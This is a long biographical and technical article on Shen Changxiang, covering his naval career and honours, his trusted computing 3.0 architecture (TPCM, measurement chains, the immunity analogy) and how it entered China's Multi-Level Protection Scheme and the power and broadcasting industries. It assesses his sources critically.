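# Shen Changxiang: from naval computing engineer to advocate of Chinese trusted computing

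## Education, naval career and honours

Shen Changxiang (沈昌祥) is a Chinese information security engineer who made his career at the Chinese navy's computing technology institute and became the country's best-known advocate of trusted computing. Trusted computing uses protected hardware to check that a computer is running the software it is supposed to run. Shen promotes a Chinese version, trusted computing 3.0, in which separate protective hardware and software check the machine while it works. He is an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. This title and its counterpart at the Chinese Academy of Sciences are the highest academic titles in engineering and science in China. Both academies elect their members, and universities publicize the results. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, celebrated the election of four of its professors in November 2025 (SJTU, 2025).

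Shen was still using the title to promote trusted computing in late 2026. On 5 November he gave the keynote at the industry's ninth annual forum in Beijing, which the organisers also billed as a stop on an academicians' tour of China. This account comes from *第九届可信计算产业发展论坛顺利举行，可信华泰独揽双榜荣誉* (2026), a promotional item on China.com (中华网) about two awards to Kexin Huatai (可信华泰), which sells trusted computing products and chairs the industry alliance that co-hosted the forum. The item is decent evidence that Shen spoke, but it doesn't reliably show how anyone outside the industry received him.

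### From Zhejiang to the navy

The fullest account of Shen's earlier life is a short staff profile from Sichuan University (四川大学), where he supervises doctoral students. He graduated from Zhejiang University's department of mathematics and mechanics in 1965. The profile then lists his committee and advisory posts, all civilian or professional, and his achievements. It gives no date of birth, military rank or naval post, and does not mention the naval institute. The only hint of where he worked is an honour from the navy.

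When the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's professional society for computing, gave Shen its lifetime achievement award for 2019, it described him as a professor at the Navy Institute of Computing Technology and praised his achievements "over the past 50 years" (CCF, 2020). That period began in about 1969, four years after his degree, which suggests a very long naval career. CCF did not say when he joined, what rank he held or whether he ever ran the institute, and the military record on those points is closed. CCF reserves the lifetime award for people over 70 with more than 40 years of work, so Shen was over 70 when he received it.

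Alongside his naval post, Shen worked at civilian universities. Besides the Sichuan position, he led a research team at Beijing University of Technology. *可信3.0战略* ("The Strategy of TC 3.0"; Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which sets out his design, lists his affiliation as a research centre at Beijing Jiaotong University. He has also held advisory posts with the state.

### The naval projects

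Sichuan University credits Shen with more than twenty major research projects and briefly identifies three of them as an information processing system for sea and land, a network for secret telegraph traffic, and a secure operating system. It gives no dates, project names or technical details. The dangers described below are therefore those of such systems in general, and the systems Shen worked on may have differed.

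The Chinese description of the first, 海陆兼容, means "compatible between sea and land". That could mean one system for naval and land forces, or one that worked both aboard ship and ashore. In either case the engineering problem is similar, because the system has to combine reports from many places, on different equipment and in different formats, into one set of data on which commanders can act. Secrecy matters, but the data must also be correct, since a commander who trusts a false position may send ships to the wrong place or fire on the wrong target. The data must also arrive on time, so the system has to keep working when a link or a machine fails.

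Sichuan University lists 《实时系统软件设计初步》 among Shen's books. It is an introduction to designing real-time software, which must respond within a fixed time, and is the only book on the list that is not about security. The subject would suit an engineer who had built such systems, though the university does not connect the book to such work.

The more familiar threat to the telegraph network was eavesdropping. Written orders and reports travel over cables and radio links, and planners have to assume that someone is listening. The sender's equipment therefore encrypts the text with a secret key, and the receiver's equipment decrypts it with the matching key. Security then depends largely on the key, which has to reach every station without anyone else obtaining it. Unlike a single line, a network also passes messages through relay stations, and if each relay decrypts them before sending them on,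 an intruder at any relay can read the traffic. The recipient also needs some assurance that an order came from the named sender and that nobody altered it on the way.

The third project dealt with threats inside the computer. An operating system allocates memory, opens files and controls which programs may run, so it is the natural place to enforce rules about secrets. In the classic military design for a secure operating system, every file has a classification and every user has a clearance. The system prevents users from reading files above their clearance. It also stops a program that has opened a secret file from copying the contents into an unclassified one, even if the user wants it to. An ordinary operating system leaves these choices to the file's owner.

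All of this depends on the operating system being intact. An attacker who replaces part of it can get round every rule it enforces, and having the system check itself does not help, because the altered software would be doing the checking. Trusted computing is one answer to that problem. It puts the first check in hardware, outside the software under suspicion. Shen's work on the secure operating system plausibly came before his advocacy of trusted computing and may have led to it, but Sichuan University gives no date for the project, and it is not in CCF's citation.

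The university says that Shen "successfully developed" (研制成功) the information system and the telegraph network, but that he "led research" (主持研究) on the operating system and made a breakthrough. This wording does not show that the navy ever put a secure operating system of his into service. The university also says that his results were widely used across the country and the armed forces, and that several reached an advanced world level, but this is an employer's praise, given without examples.

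### Honours and prizes

The table lists the honours by date, with undated ones at the end. Sichuan University's profile is the source for all of them, and CCF separately confirms the lifetime award and the Academy membership.

| Date | Honour | Given by | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1993 | Delegate to the Seventh National People's Congress, China's legislature | An elected office | Not a research honour |
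| May 1995 | Academician | Chinese Academy of Engineering | Engineering achievement; the profile does not say which work |
| 1996 | First military award for major professional and technical contributions | The armed forces, going by its title | Technical work for the military |
| 2002 | Fourth Guanghua Engineering Science and Technology Prize | Administered by the Chinese Academy of Engineering | Engineering achievement |
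| 2016 | First China cybersecurity outstanding talent award | The profile names no body | Standing in cybersecurity |
| 2019 | Lifetime achievement award | China Computer Federation | Information security and trusted computing |
| Undated | "Model naval science and technology worker" | The navy, going by its title | Service to naval science and technology |
| Undated | National title of young or middle-aged expert with outstanding contributions | The profile names no body | Outstanding contributions, field not given |

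Shen must have received the title in the last entry well before 2019, because it is for young or middle-aged people and he was already over 70 that year. Sichuan University mentions it in the same sentence as his 2019 lifetime award, which wrongly suggests that he received them together.

For most of these honours, the only evidence of what they recognised is the title, and none of the titles mentions trusted computing. The phrase first appears in the lifetime award, which CCF announced in January 2020, nearly 25 years after the Academy elected him. CCF called Shen an expert in information system engineering who had made "great contribution and breakthrough progress" in information security and trusted computing. Some of the earlier juries may have had his trusted computing work in mind, at least in 2016, the year of his paper on the 3.0 design, but nothing in the public wording shows it.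 He is now introduced as an academician at trusted computing events, but it is safer to treat that title as recognition of his engineering work up to 1995 than as an endorsement of the design he has promoted since.

CCF's praise is also rather general, naming two fields and a span of years. When the federation gave the same award that year to Wei Daozheng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, it named a particular result, main path sensitization, which is a method for testing electronic circuits. Secrecy may explain some of the difference, since a civilian society cannot always describe a naval engineer's best work. CCF was also honouring one of its own fellows, who, according to Sichuan University, heads the federation's committee on information secrecy.

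Besides these personal honours, Sichuan University credits Shen with seven national science and technology progress prizes (two first-class, two second-class and three third-class) and more than ten progress prizes from the armed forces. It does not give the years or name the winning projects.

Missing project names are not unusual in this prize. In a list of its own staff's awards, unrelated to Shen, Tsinghua University (清华大学) describes two first-class national prizes from 2008 only as "special project (classified)". Each prize goes to a project, and the contributors are ranked. The Tsinghua list includes a first-class prize for which its professor ranked seventh. Shen's seven prizes show a long record of work that the state valued, but he may have led all seven projects or been one of many contributors to some of them.

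Beijing University of Technology (BJUT) lists three further prizes for the team he later led there: a second-class national science and technology progress prize, a second-class progress prize from the city of Beijing, and a first-class Wu Wenjun prize, which is awarded for work in artificial intelligence. These prizes are much more closely linked to trusted computing, because BJUT describes the team's subject as "active immune trusted computing" and reports that broadcasting and electricity supply systems use some of the results. BJUT does not date the prizes, so one or more of them may be older than CCF's citation. It is also unclear whether the team's national prize is one of the two second-class prizes in Sichuan University's count, so adding the two lists together could count it twice.

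## How trusted computing 3.0 is meant to work

Trusted computing takes a fingerprint of each program before the program starts and stores the record in hardware that ordinary software cannot rewrite, to keep intruders from tampering with its checks.

### Hashes, measurement and the root of trust

A hash function turns any amount of data, from a password to a whole operating system, into a number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one byte gives an output that looks unrelated to the first. With a good hash function, nobody can practically build a second file with the same hash, so the number works as a fingerprint. In trusted computing, measuring a piece of code or data means computing its hash to compare it with an expected value.

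Something has to take the first measurement, and nothing comes before it to check it. Engineers call this component the root of trust, because they trust it without a check and start all other checks from it. In an ordinary PC the first measurement falls to a small part of the firmware, the built-in software (often still called the BIOS) that starts the machine. A separate security chip, the trusted platform module (TPM), stores the results. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an international industry consortium, writes the chip's specification. As Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, explain, software cannot write directly to the TPM registers that hold measurements. It can only ask the chip to "extend" a register, and the chip then computes:

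new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is the hash function, and || means joining two values end to end.

Suppose a server starts three components in turn: its firmware, a boot loader that finds the operating system, and the kernel, which is the operating system's core. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses three-digit measurements and a simplified hash function, H. H puts the measurement after the register's old value to make a six-digit number, then returns the remainder after division by 997. The register starts at 000.

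| Step | Measurement, clean firmware | Register | Measurement, altered firmware | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust measures the firmware, then starts it | 412 | 412 | 839 | 839 |
| Firmware measures the boot loader, then starts it | 685 | 924 | 685 | 211 |
| Boot loader measures the kernel, then starts it | 150 | 928 | 150 | 783 |

In the clean run, the second step joins 412 and 685 to make 412685, which leaves a remainder of 924. In the altered run, an intruder has changed one byte of the firmware, so the firmware's measurement changes from 412 to 839. The intruder did not change the boot loader or the kernel, but the register still ends at 783 instead of 928.

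The altered firmware cannot erase this evidence, because the root of trust recorded 839 before the firmware ran. The firmware could still send a false measurement for the boot loader to bring the register back to 928. In the toy example, a number that does this is easy to find (401 works), but with a real hash function, finding one is computationally infeasible. According to *BootKeeper* (2019), the only way to reach a given value is to repeat the same measurements in the same order.

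The weak point is the first piece of code. An intruder who can rewrite it can send 412, 685 and 150 to the chip whatever the machine is running. Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, therefore say manufacturers should completely write-protect it. Much of the case for Shen's design rests on doubt about how well manufacturers do this.

Register values have no effect until they are used, either for attestation or for sealing. In attestation, a remote server checks the machine's state by sending a random number, which the TPM signs together with the register values. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old answer. In sealing, the TPM releases a key only when the registers hold the right values. Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption uses sealing, so a disk stays locked if malware has changed the boot loader.

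### Shen's three generations

Shen presents his design as the latest stage in the history of trusted computing. *The Strategy of TC 3.0* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) divides that history into three stages. In the first, trusted computing 1.0, engineers sought reliability by tracing faults and keeping redundant backups so that a system could survive a broken part. Trusted computing 2.0 came with the TPM, which used a chip as the root of trust and offered measurement, protected storage and reporting for a single computer. Shen and his co-authors object that its designers did not consider security at the level of computer architecture, which made active defence difficult. In trusted computing 3.0, protection runs in parallel with computing, and the system can measure and control the whole process without human intervention.

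Shen's numbering makes the stages look more like successive replacements than they were. Redundancy guards against accidents and a TPM helps detect tampering, so a data centre may well want both. The TPM has also kept developing. TCG's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025), a public set of requirements for evaluating the chips, removed the ageing SHA-1 hash function that the older TPM 1.2 had depended on. Shen's "trusted computing 2.0" is easily confused with "TPM 2.0", a version of the TCG's specification, but it covers every TPM.

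### The parts of the Chinese design

The trusted cryptography module (TCM) hashes, signs, encrypts and protects keys, much as a TPM does, but with Chinese algorithms. The different algorithms matter more for Chinese regulation and independence than for architecture. Osborn and Challener describe the TCM as China's own version of TPM 1.2, and report that Dell and Lenovo installed it in computers they sold in China. The first public draft of TPM 2.0 also included the Chinese algorithms. Even Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0*, which describes the company's own product, classes both the TCM and the TPM as "early passive trusted modules".

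The main change is the trusted platform control module (TPCM), the Chinese root of trust, which starts before the main processor and checks the firmware first. This order depends on physical wiring. The Chinese patent application *TPCM authentication trusted starting method and device based on X86 platform* describes a switch that first connects the firmware memory chip to the TPCM. The circuit then powers the processor and switches the memory chip's connection. *Dual system trusted terminal computing architecture based on TPCM RoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper Shen co-wrote, also describes a TPCM that controls the processor's power.

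On a server, the TPCM can sit in the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the hardware and usually powers up first. The Trusted Computing Industry Alliance's *Technical Specification for TPCM Based on BMC* (2025), which Beijing University of Technology, Huawei and Kexin Huatai helped draft, sets rules for this. The TPCM must have its own processor core within the controller's chip. The protective side may access all the host's resources, but the host may not access the protective side and can communicate with it only through a secure channel.

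Other engineers have tried putting the module elsewhere. *Research and implementation of key technologies of TPCM based on secure SSD* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds it into a solid-state drive. *TeTPCM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the need to modify hardware has greatly limited the spread of trusted computing, and puts the TPCM in a protected area of a Chinese Phytium processor. This removes the need for a separate chip, but it gives up some of the separation that Shen's design is supposed to provide, because the checks depend on the same processor as the software being checked.

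The trusted software base is protective software that runs beside the host's ordinary software. It interprets the security policy and determines whether a measurement is acceptable, while the TPCM gives it access to the host and the TCM does the cryptography. To monitor the operating system, it also needs agents, which are small programs in the host that collect data and intercept actions. Because these agents run in the host, the protective software is less separate from it than a diagram of two parallel systems suggests.

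Shen and his colleagues use a three-party connection to extend the scheme to networks. In the attestation that Osborn and Challener describe, a server checks a client and decides whether to admit it. In the Chinese design, the two machines are peers that can verify each other, and a management centre decides on access. Xia (2021), who worked at Kexin Huatai, describes one vendor's version in *Design and implementation of trusted network connection based on trusted root*. The TPCM measures the system as it runs and signs a report, which lets the two ends identify and verify each other.

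These parts fit into a framework of a trusted computing environment, a trusted boundary where traffic enters, and a trusted communication network. A single security management centre oversees all three. It issues policies, keeps the reference values that measurements must match, and manages audits. Shen and his colleagues present the framework as an upgrade to existing protection under the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, China's compulsory system for grading information systems by importance.

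In the proposed design for a cloud service, each host machine supplies a virtual root of trust to its virtual machines, and equipment at the cloud's edge checks incoming connections. A third party that both provider and customer accept, possibly a government department, monitors the service. Central management makes it easier to apply one policy across thousands of machines, but it also creates an attractive target. Anyone who takes over the centre could change the reference values so that malicious software counts as approved.

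### One unauthorised change, at start-up and at run time

Suppose an intruder with administrator rights hides a back door in a server's kernel file and waits for the next restart. When the server powers up, the TPCM checks the firmware, finds it unchanged and lets the processor run it. An agent in the firmware helps check the boot loader, and an agent in the boot loader then helps check the kernel. The alliance's specification includes a sample interface for this last step, in which the agent sends the kernel's hash and version to the protective side, then requests the result, which is 0 for success or 1 for failure. Because the altered kernel's hash does not match the reference value, the result is 1 and the kernel should not start.

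If the intruder had changed the firmware instead, the TPCM itself would have detected the change before the processor ran anything. This firmware check is the strongest point in the design. The kernel check is weaker, at least in the sample interface, because the TPCM has to rely on a hash computed by host software. That software can be trusted only because an earlier link in the chain checked it, so beyond the firmware the Chinese design works rather like the TPM's chain of measurements. The main difference is that the Chinese design produces a verdict at each step. The sample interface is not compulsory, and products can do more. Huawei says that the protective side in its products proactively measures the boot loader and kernel.

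An intruder could also load the same back door into the running kernel as a new module, without waiting for a restart. *Trusted Platform Control Module*, in the documentation for the Linux-based operating system openEuler, describes how an agent in the host should collect run-time data and pass it to the TPCM, which should forward it to the trusted software base for comparison with policy. The back door is not on the approved list, so the software base should reject it. Huawei says its system can respond by blocking a module, stopping a process, disabling a compromised processor core or forcing a reboot.

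The intruder's obvious next move is to attack the agent. The alliance's specification therefore has the trusted software base measure the operating system's agent as well, but a measurement can become outdated. *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker with enough privileges could alter code and data in memory after a TPM-based system had measured them, while the TPM's register still held the measurement of the clean version. Repeated checks leave less time for such changes but may not prevent them, since an intruder might disable the agent, load the back door and restore the agent between two measurements.

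### Is the international design passive?

Advocates of trusted computing 3.0 often call the TPM passive. This is true of the chip on its own, as Osborn and Challener acknowledge. The TCG wanted to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so it designed a chip that responds only to commands from the computer's software. *A Novel Design of Trusted Platform Control Module* bases its case for the TPCM on this weakness. The TPM is a subordinate device, and the first measurement takes place in the BIOS, where an intruder may be able to tamper with it. The paper proposes moving that measurement into a chip that starts first and takes control of the computer.

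But computers rarely depend on a TPM alone. With secure boot, which Microsoft introduced in Windows 8, the firmware checks the boot loader's digital signature before running it and can stop the boot if the signature is invalid. This is active control, though by the firmware rather than the TPM. Some processors also contain a hardware-protected root of trust, which addresses much of the worry about a tampered BIOS. Huawei lists such a root as a feature of its Kunpeng servers, separately from the TPCM.

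A processor can start a new chain of trust on a machine whose operating system is not trusted. *Automated verification of dynamic root of trust protocols (long version)* (2017) describes how the processor measures a small start-up program itself, then has the TPM reset a register and record the result. Run-time monitoring is not unique to the Chinese design either. *Peacock* (2026) presents a system that monitors firmware as it runs and responds to attacks.

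On Shen's side, Huang and colleagues argue that the basic design of modern computers never included an independent protective component, so features such as secure boot are additions to a flawed structure. That may be accurate history, but it is weak evidence about whether the additions work. Their better argument is about timing. Secure boot finishes at start-up, while the TPCM is supposed to keep checking and intervene whenever something changes.

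Another issue is who controls the root of trust. CNCF (2025), a foundation for open-source cloud software, notes that Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting data during processing tie attestation to the processor's maker, which it considers a problem for businesses that want independence. The concern is sharper in China, where Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2016) say in *TC Assurance Architecture for Cybersecurity Infrastructure Based on Active Defense* that local institutions should develop key security systems. A Chinese TPCM would reduce dependence on foreign processor makers, but its users would have to trust the TPCM's maker and whoever runs the management centre.

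"Passive" is therefore a fair description of the TPM, but it is misleading for a whole computer that combines a TPM with secure boot and a processor-based root of trust. The Chinese design adds a separate controller that starts first and remains able to stop the host. That difference is substantial, but smaller than the terms "passive" and "active" suggest.

### How far the immunity analogy goes

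Shen and his colleagues compare trusted computing 3.0 to the human immune system. They say it can tell "self" from "non-self" in real time and so prevent attackers from exploiting vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues go further and claim that a system can become immune to known and unknown threats, partly because unverified programs cannot run.

Traditional antivirus software looks for files already known to be malicious, so it can miss new ones. A list of approved programs blocks everything not on it, including malware nobody has seen before. Such a list suits machines with a fixed job, like those that control an electricity grid, because the approved software seldom changes.

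"Immune" is too strong a word, though, because a matching fingerprint shows only that a program is the same as the approved version, which may have flaws. For example, a web server program might have a bug in the way it handles long requests, and an attacker could send a request that makes it hand over its customer database. No file would have changed and no new program would have started, so every fingerprint would still match and the program would still be "self" in Shen's terms. Approved software can also do harm when it opens a malicious document or runs a malicious script. And if a supplier shipped a program with a back door, the reference value would include the back door, and the check would reject any attempt to remove it until the management centre approved a clean version.

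The design has some defences beyond fingerprints. Under the alliance's specification, run-time measurement covers the safety of a program's behaviour as well as its integrity. Zhang and colleagues also want access controls that limit what each program can read or change. A rule that blocks the web server from payroll records would limit the damage from a break-in. It would not protect the customer database, which the server needs to read, unless another rule could distinguish the attacker's request from a normal one. People have to think of these rules beforehand, whereas a human immune system can learn from an infection.

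Strict lists also complicate security updates. An update changes a program's fingerprint, so the management centre has to approve the new value before the machine will accept the update. If approval is slow, the machine keeps running the version with the known flaw.

It is hard to say how well TPCM products cope with any of this, because there appear to be no independent public evaluations of them and no published accounts of their weaknesses. Chinese researchers have tested trusted computing products more generally. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2010), in *Research on theory and key technology of trusted computing platform security testing*, found flaws in existing products, and *Research on Trusted Computing Technology* reports China's first practical test system for such platforms, but neither evaluates the TPCM. Huawei says its system has an enhanced-level certificate under the highest security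 level that trusted computing 3.0 defines, but Huawei sells the system, and the certificate is based on the design's own criteria.

The TPM has faced much harsher public scrutiny. *A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) reported two kinds of attack on it. *TPM Genie* (Boone, 2018) showed that a device on the wires between the TPM and the rest of the computer could undermine measured boot, attestation and sealing.

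The lack of similar findings about the TPCM is weak evidence that it is safer. Researchers can find a TPM in most business PCs, but openEuler's documentation lists only one server model and one management card that support its TPCM feature. Outside testers could sensibly start with Boone's attack, since some TPCM designs also depend on connections between separate chips.

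## How the design entered national policy and industry

Shen had good access to the Chinese state, but his known government posts were advisory. Sichuan University lists him as a member of the State Council's expert advisory committee on informatization, an adviser to the office of the national cryptography commission, and a standing committee member of the Academy's division of information and electronic engineering. It gives no dates of service.

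"Informatization" is the Chinese government's word for bringing computers and networks into public administration and the economy. The expert committee advised on it, while a leading group of senior politicians made the decisions. Premier Zhu Rongji chaired that group's first meeting in late 2001, and the future Party leader Hu Jintao was one of its vice-heads, according to CERNET's *Premier Calls for More Efforts to Boost IT Industry* (2001). Five years later, the State Council's informatization office still described its arrangements for consulting experts as preliminary in *中国信息化发展报告2006* (2006), a report on the country's progress. Shen was one of several experts on the committee, including the cryptographer Feng Dengguo, who directed the State Key Laboratory of Information Security.

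The cryptography office was a regulator that helped decide which encryption products companies could sell in China. Shen advised it, but its officials made the decisions. The office became the State Cryptography Administration in 2005. The university's profile uses the old name, which suggests that he took the post before then.

The Academy's divisions carry out studies for the government, and Shen's advice in this role is documented. An Academy consulting project on cyberspace security strategy funded the 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which Shen co-wrote. The paper called for pilot projects and for standards on trusted computing.

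He later gained more similar titles. *国产化创新要坚持三条控制底线* (ZoTrus, 2023), a blog post by the head of a company that sells digital certificates, introduces him as an adviser to the expert committee of the Party's central cyberspace office. It also lists him as a member of a national advisory committee for the chip industry and an expert group on merging the telephone, broadcasting and internet networks.

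### The Multi-Level Protection Scheme

Trusted computing reached ordinary operators mainly through the Multi-Level Protection Scheme. A 1994 State Council regulation established that China would protect computer systems by grade, and put the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, in charge. A 1999 national standard defined five grades. In 2007 four agencies issued rules requiring operators to grade their systems and register any at grade two or above with the police. In 2008 the baseline standard, GB/T 22239, set detailed requirements for each grade.

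Shen was writing about the graded protection scheme well before his "3.0" work. The reference lists of his 2016 papers include his articles on it from 2004 and 2008. By 2016, he and his co-authors were openly complaining that managers neglected the scheme, that attackers could easily bypass security products that depended on the operating platform, and that the standards had fallen behind cloud computing and the internet of things. They recommended building active immunity into the scheme and writing new standards for these technologies.

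The government published a new edition of GB/T 22239 in May 2019, and it took effect that December as the core of what officials call version 2.0 of China's classified protection scheme for cybersecurity. The new edition added requirements for cloud services, mobile networks, connected devices and industrial control systems. It also introduced "trusted verification" (可信验证) at every grade for which it sets out requirements. This check starts from a root of trust. The standard's technical chapters cover the communication network, the boundary, the computing environment and a management centre, which are also the parts of Shen's framework.

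The sequence is consistent with Shen having influenced version 2.0, but doesn't prove that he did. Cloud computing was an obvious gap that many experts would have wanted to fill. Shen's framework also built on "traditional triple protection", so its basic layout was older than trusted computing 3.0.

### What the rules require

The table lists the grades defined in the 2007 rules alongside the trusted verification described in the 2019 standard. Each grade includes the checks in the row above it. The standard omits the requirements for grade five, which covers systems whose failure would do especially serious harm to national security.

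| Grade | Harm that a failure could do | Optional trusted verification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm to individuals or organisations | Check the boot loader and system programs, and raise an alarm if they have changed |
| 2 | Serious harm to individuals or organisations, or harm to public order | Also check important settings and applications, and send a record to the management centre |
| 3 | Serious harm to public order, or harm to national security | Also check applications at key points while they run |
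| 4 | Especially serious harm to public order, or serious harm to national security | Also check applications at every point while they run, and correlate the results |

The third column is optional because the trusted verification clauses use 可 ("may") throughout, rather than 应 ("shall"), which Chinese standards use for requirements. Even a grade-four operator may therefore go without trusted verification. By contrast, the standard uses "shall" for basic measures such as verifying users' identities and keeping audit logs. The clauses refer only to a root of trust and don't name the TPCM, whose national standard did not appear until 2021.

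Operators still have reasons to install trusted computing. An appendix to the 2019 standard recommends it for higher-grade systems, and the companion standard for assessors includes trusted verification among the things to examine. A company preparing for an inspection may well find it easier to buy a product than to explain why it has none. Huawei names technical compliance as one of the pressures behind its trusted computing product.

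The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires network operators to follow the protection scheme. A separate provision requires the central and provincial governments to promote "secure and trusted" (安全可信) network products and services. The 2021 regulation on critical information infrastructure, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and finance, requires operators to give priority to buying such products. They must also pass a security review if a purchase could affect national security.

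Neither text ties "secure and trusted" to trusted computing (可信计算), though the two are easy to confuse in Chinese because both use the word 可信, "trusted". When the law took effect, an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, explained that the phrase meant suppliers should not use their products to take customers' data, control customers' systems or exploit customers' dependence on them. Having a TPCM is neither necessary nor sufficient for a product to meet that description.

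Shen reads more into these texts. At the November 2026 industry forum, 中华网 reported, he traced the strategic status of trusted computing to "multiple requirements" in the Cybersecurity Law, the national cyberspace strategy and the protection scheme. His supporters make a similar claim. 中华网's *从跟随到定义，可信计算3.0主动免疫领跑国际AI安全* (2026), a promotional article, places trusted computing 3.0 within the version 2.0 standards and cites GB/T 29829-2013 as a basis for compliance. That standard, which covers cryptographic support for trusted computing, came out six years before version 2.0. It would be more accurate to say that version 2.0 encourages a function that Shen's design can provide.

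The broadcasting regulator later issued its own version of the baseline, *Baseline for classified protection of broadcasting cybersecurity* (2021), so graded protection also became an industry rule for broadcasters. *操作系统政府采购需求标准（2023 年版）* (2023) sets separate requirements for government purchases of operating systems. For desktop systems, its compulsory items include Chinese cryptographic algorithms and access to source code for outside review. Party and government bodies from township level upwards must also require a state security assessment. The desktop list has no item for trusted computing, though it would have been a natural place for the state to make Shen's technology compulsory on office computers if it had wanted to.

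### The alliance and the wider field

The Trusted Computing Industry Alliance brought suppliers, researchers and customers together. Sixty institutes and companies founded it in 2014, according to China Daily's *Zhongguancun pioneers improving national cyber information security* (2016). The founders included the state-owned group China Electronics, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, Beijing University of Technology and the China Electric Power Research Institute. In 2016 Cheng Chunping was the alliance's president, and Shen directed its science and technology steering committee.

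That year Shen and colleagues reported that the alliance had more than 180 members and 13 professional committees. They also reported more than 40 organisations involved in setting standards and more than 40 patents, but those two figures cover trusted computing 3.0 as a whole. All these figures come from the project's own leaders, and the membership count shows interest in the technology but does not measure sales.

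The publicity for the 2026 forum gives no newer count. The alliance's chair, Kexin Huatai, is a China Electronics company founded in 2012. It is a leading seller of the technology that the alliance helps to define by publishing voluntary standards.

Many people besides Shen built Chinese trusted computing. Wuhan University and the company Jetway were developing hardware for it in the early 2000s, a decade before the alliance existed. Zhang Huanguo of Wuhan University co-wrote Shen's long 2010 survey of trusted computing. The cryptography regulator and several companies developed the TCM. Feng Dengguo's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences worked on attestation, and *Research on Trusted Computing Technology* describes the group's methods for proving a computer's security properties and for authenticating a machine anonymously. The group built on the international TCG specifications that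 Shen wanted to move beyond. Shen's most distinctive contribution was to promote one architecture that combined these pieces and to keep pressing the state to adopt it.

### Broadcasting and the power grid

The best-known deployments are in television and electricity. Shen and colleagues said in the English text of their 2016 paper that trusted computing products were protecting "closed-circuit TV (CCTV)" systems and the national power grid's dispatching system, and that these defences met the fourth grade of the protection scheme.

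"Closed-circuit TV" is almost certainly a mistranslation of China Central Television, the state broadcaster, which also used the initials CCTV. BJUT lists "radio and television", not security cameras, among the uses of the team's work. The grade also supports this reading. An attacker who took over a national broadcaster could show false news to hundreds of millions of people. Grade four is meant for that sort of harm, and few security camera systems would qualify.

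The evidence for television comes from Shen's paper and his university. The power industry is better documented because its own engineers have written about the technology. In *Development and Process of Cybersecurity Protection Architecture for Smart Grid Dispatching and Control Systems* (2015), Gao, Xin and colleagues from the China Electric Power Research Institute and State Grid's national dispatching centre divided the history of dispatch security into three stages. Engineers first defended the network's perimeter, then applied graded protection, and later adopted active protection based on trusted computing. The work was funded partly by a State Grid project on using trusted computing in dispatch systems and partly by a national research programme.

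This shows that a major customer took the idea seriously and put money into it. The evidence isn't fully independent, since the research institute was also a founder of the alliance. The paper also proposes an architecture rather than reporting how one performed under attack. Interest spread beyond State Grid. Xi, Li and colleagues, who worked for China Southern Power Grid, the country's other large grid company, proposed a related scheme for small computers built into power equipment in *Cyber Security Protection of Power System Equipment Based on Chip-Level Trusted Computing* (2022).

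According to BJUT, Shen's team set up a "key demonstration base" under the police ministry's leadership. The base's name refers to both version 2.0 of the protection scheme and trusted computing 3.0. The ministry runs the scheme, so its support gave Shen's design an official standing that an ordinary vendor would struggle to get, even while the relevant clauses remained optional.

### Windows in government offices

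China's disputes with Microsoft over government computers raised many of the same questions about control, but the news coverage centred on another engineer, Ni Guangnan, an academician and long-standing campaigner for Chinese operating systems. On 16 May 2014 the central government's purchasing centre barred Windows 8 from the computers it bought. The order appeared in a notice about energy-saving products and gave no reason, according to *剖析中央禁裝Windows 8*, by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK. Microsoft told Pagliery (2014), in *China bans Windows 8 from government computers*, that the reference to Windows 8 had surprised it. RTHK and Beijing Review (2014) both quoted Ni as an expert.

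Two years later, Ni was again the main source for Liu Yan's *自主操作系统啥时能进“场”* (2016) in Science and Technology Daily. He said that Windows 10 was not on the government purchasing list, and that an operating system industry alliance had found its kernel essentially the same as Windows 8's. Liu added that Windows had 94.25 per cent of China's desktop market in 2015.

Microsoft sought a compromise by forming a joint venture, CMIT, with the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group in 2016. The venture's Windows 10 China Government Edition was ready in May 2017, with China Customs and the city of Shanghai among its first customers, according to Fortune (2017). The edition let the Chinese side use its own encryption and control both updates and telemetry (the data Windows sends back about its use), as BetaNews explained in *Windows 10 China Government Edition allows China to control encryption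 and telemetry*.

The compromise did not last. In August 2026, Channel Insider's *China’s Early Windows 10 Phase-Out Raises New Migration Challenges* relayed a Bloomberg report that the Ministry of State Security had told several state-linked bodies to remove the special edition. CMIT had planned to retire it in February 2027.

None of these reports describes Shen as taking part in the decisions. His views on cryptography and foreign technology clearly matched official attitudes, but that is not evidence that he helped ban Windows 8 or reject Windows 10.

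### The argument over domestic technology

Shen's position on foreign technology is clearest in a slide from a February 2023 talk, which the ZoTrus blog reproduced and discussed. He named trusted computing, certificates based on Chinese cryptography and Chinese cryptographic devices as three "bottom lines" for the country's sovereignty over cryptography. A digital certificate vouches for the identity of a website, device or person. A foreign company that issues certificates could in theory revoke them, and Chinese services that depend on them could stop working. The blogger sells Chinese certificates and so had an obvious reason to welcome the talk.

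Ni made the broader case in a newspaper article, *政府操作系统应确保自主可控* (2017). He distinguished security from controllability, arguing that a product may work properly and pass every security test but still let its maker monitor or manipulate it. He wanted government offices to replace Windows and Intel-type processors with Chinese technology, much as the armed forces had moved from the American GPS to the Chinese BeiDou satellites. He thought a government edition of Windows would undercut Chinese products that had taken one or two decades to develop.

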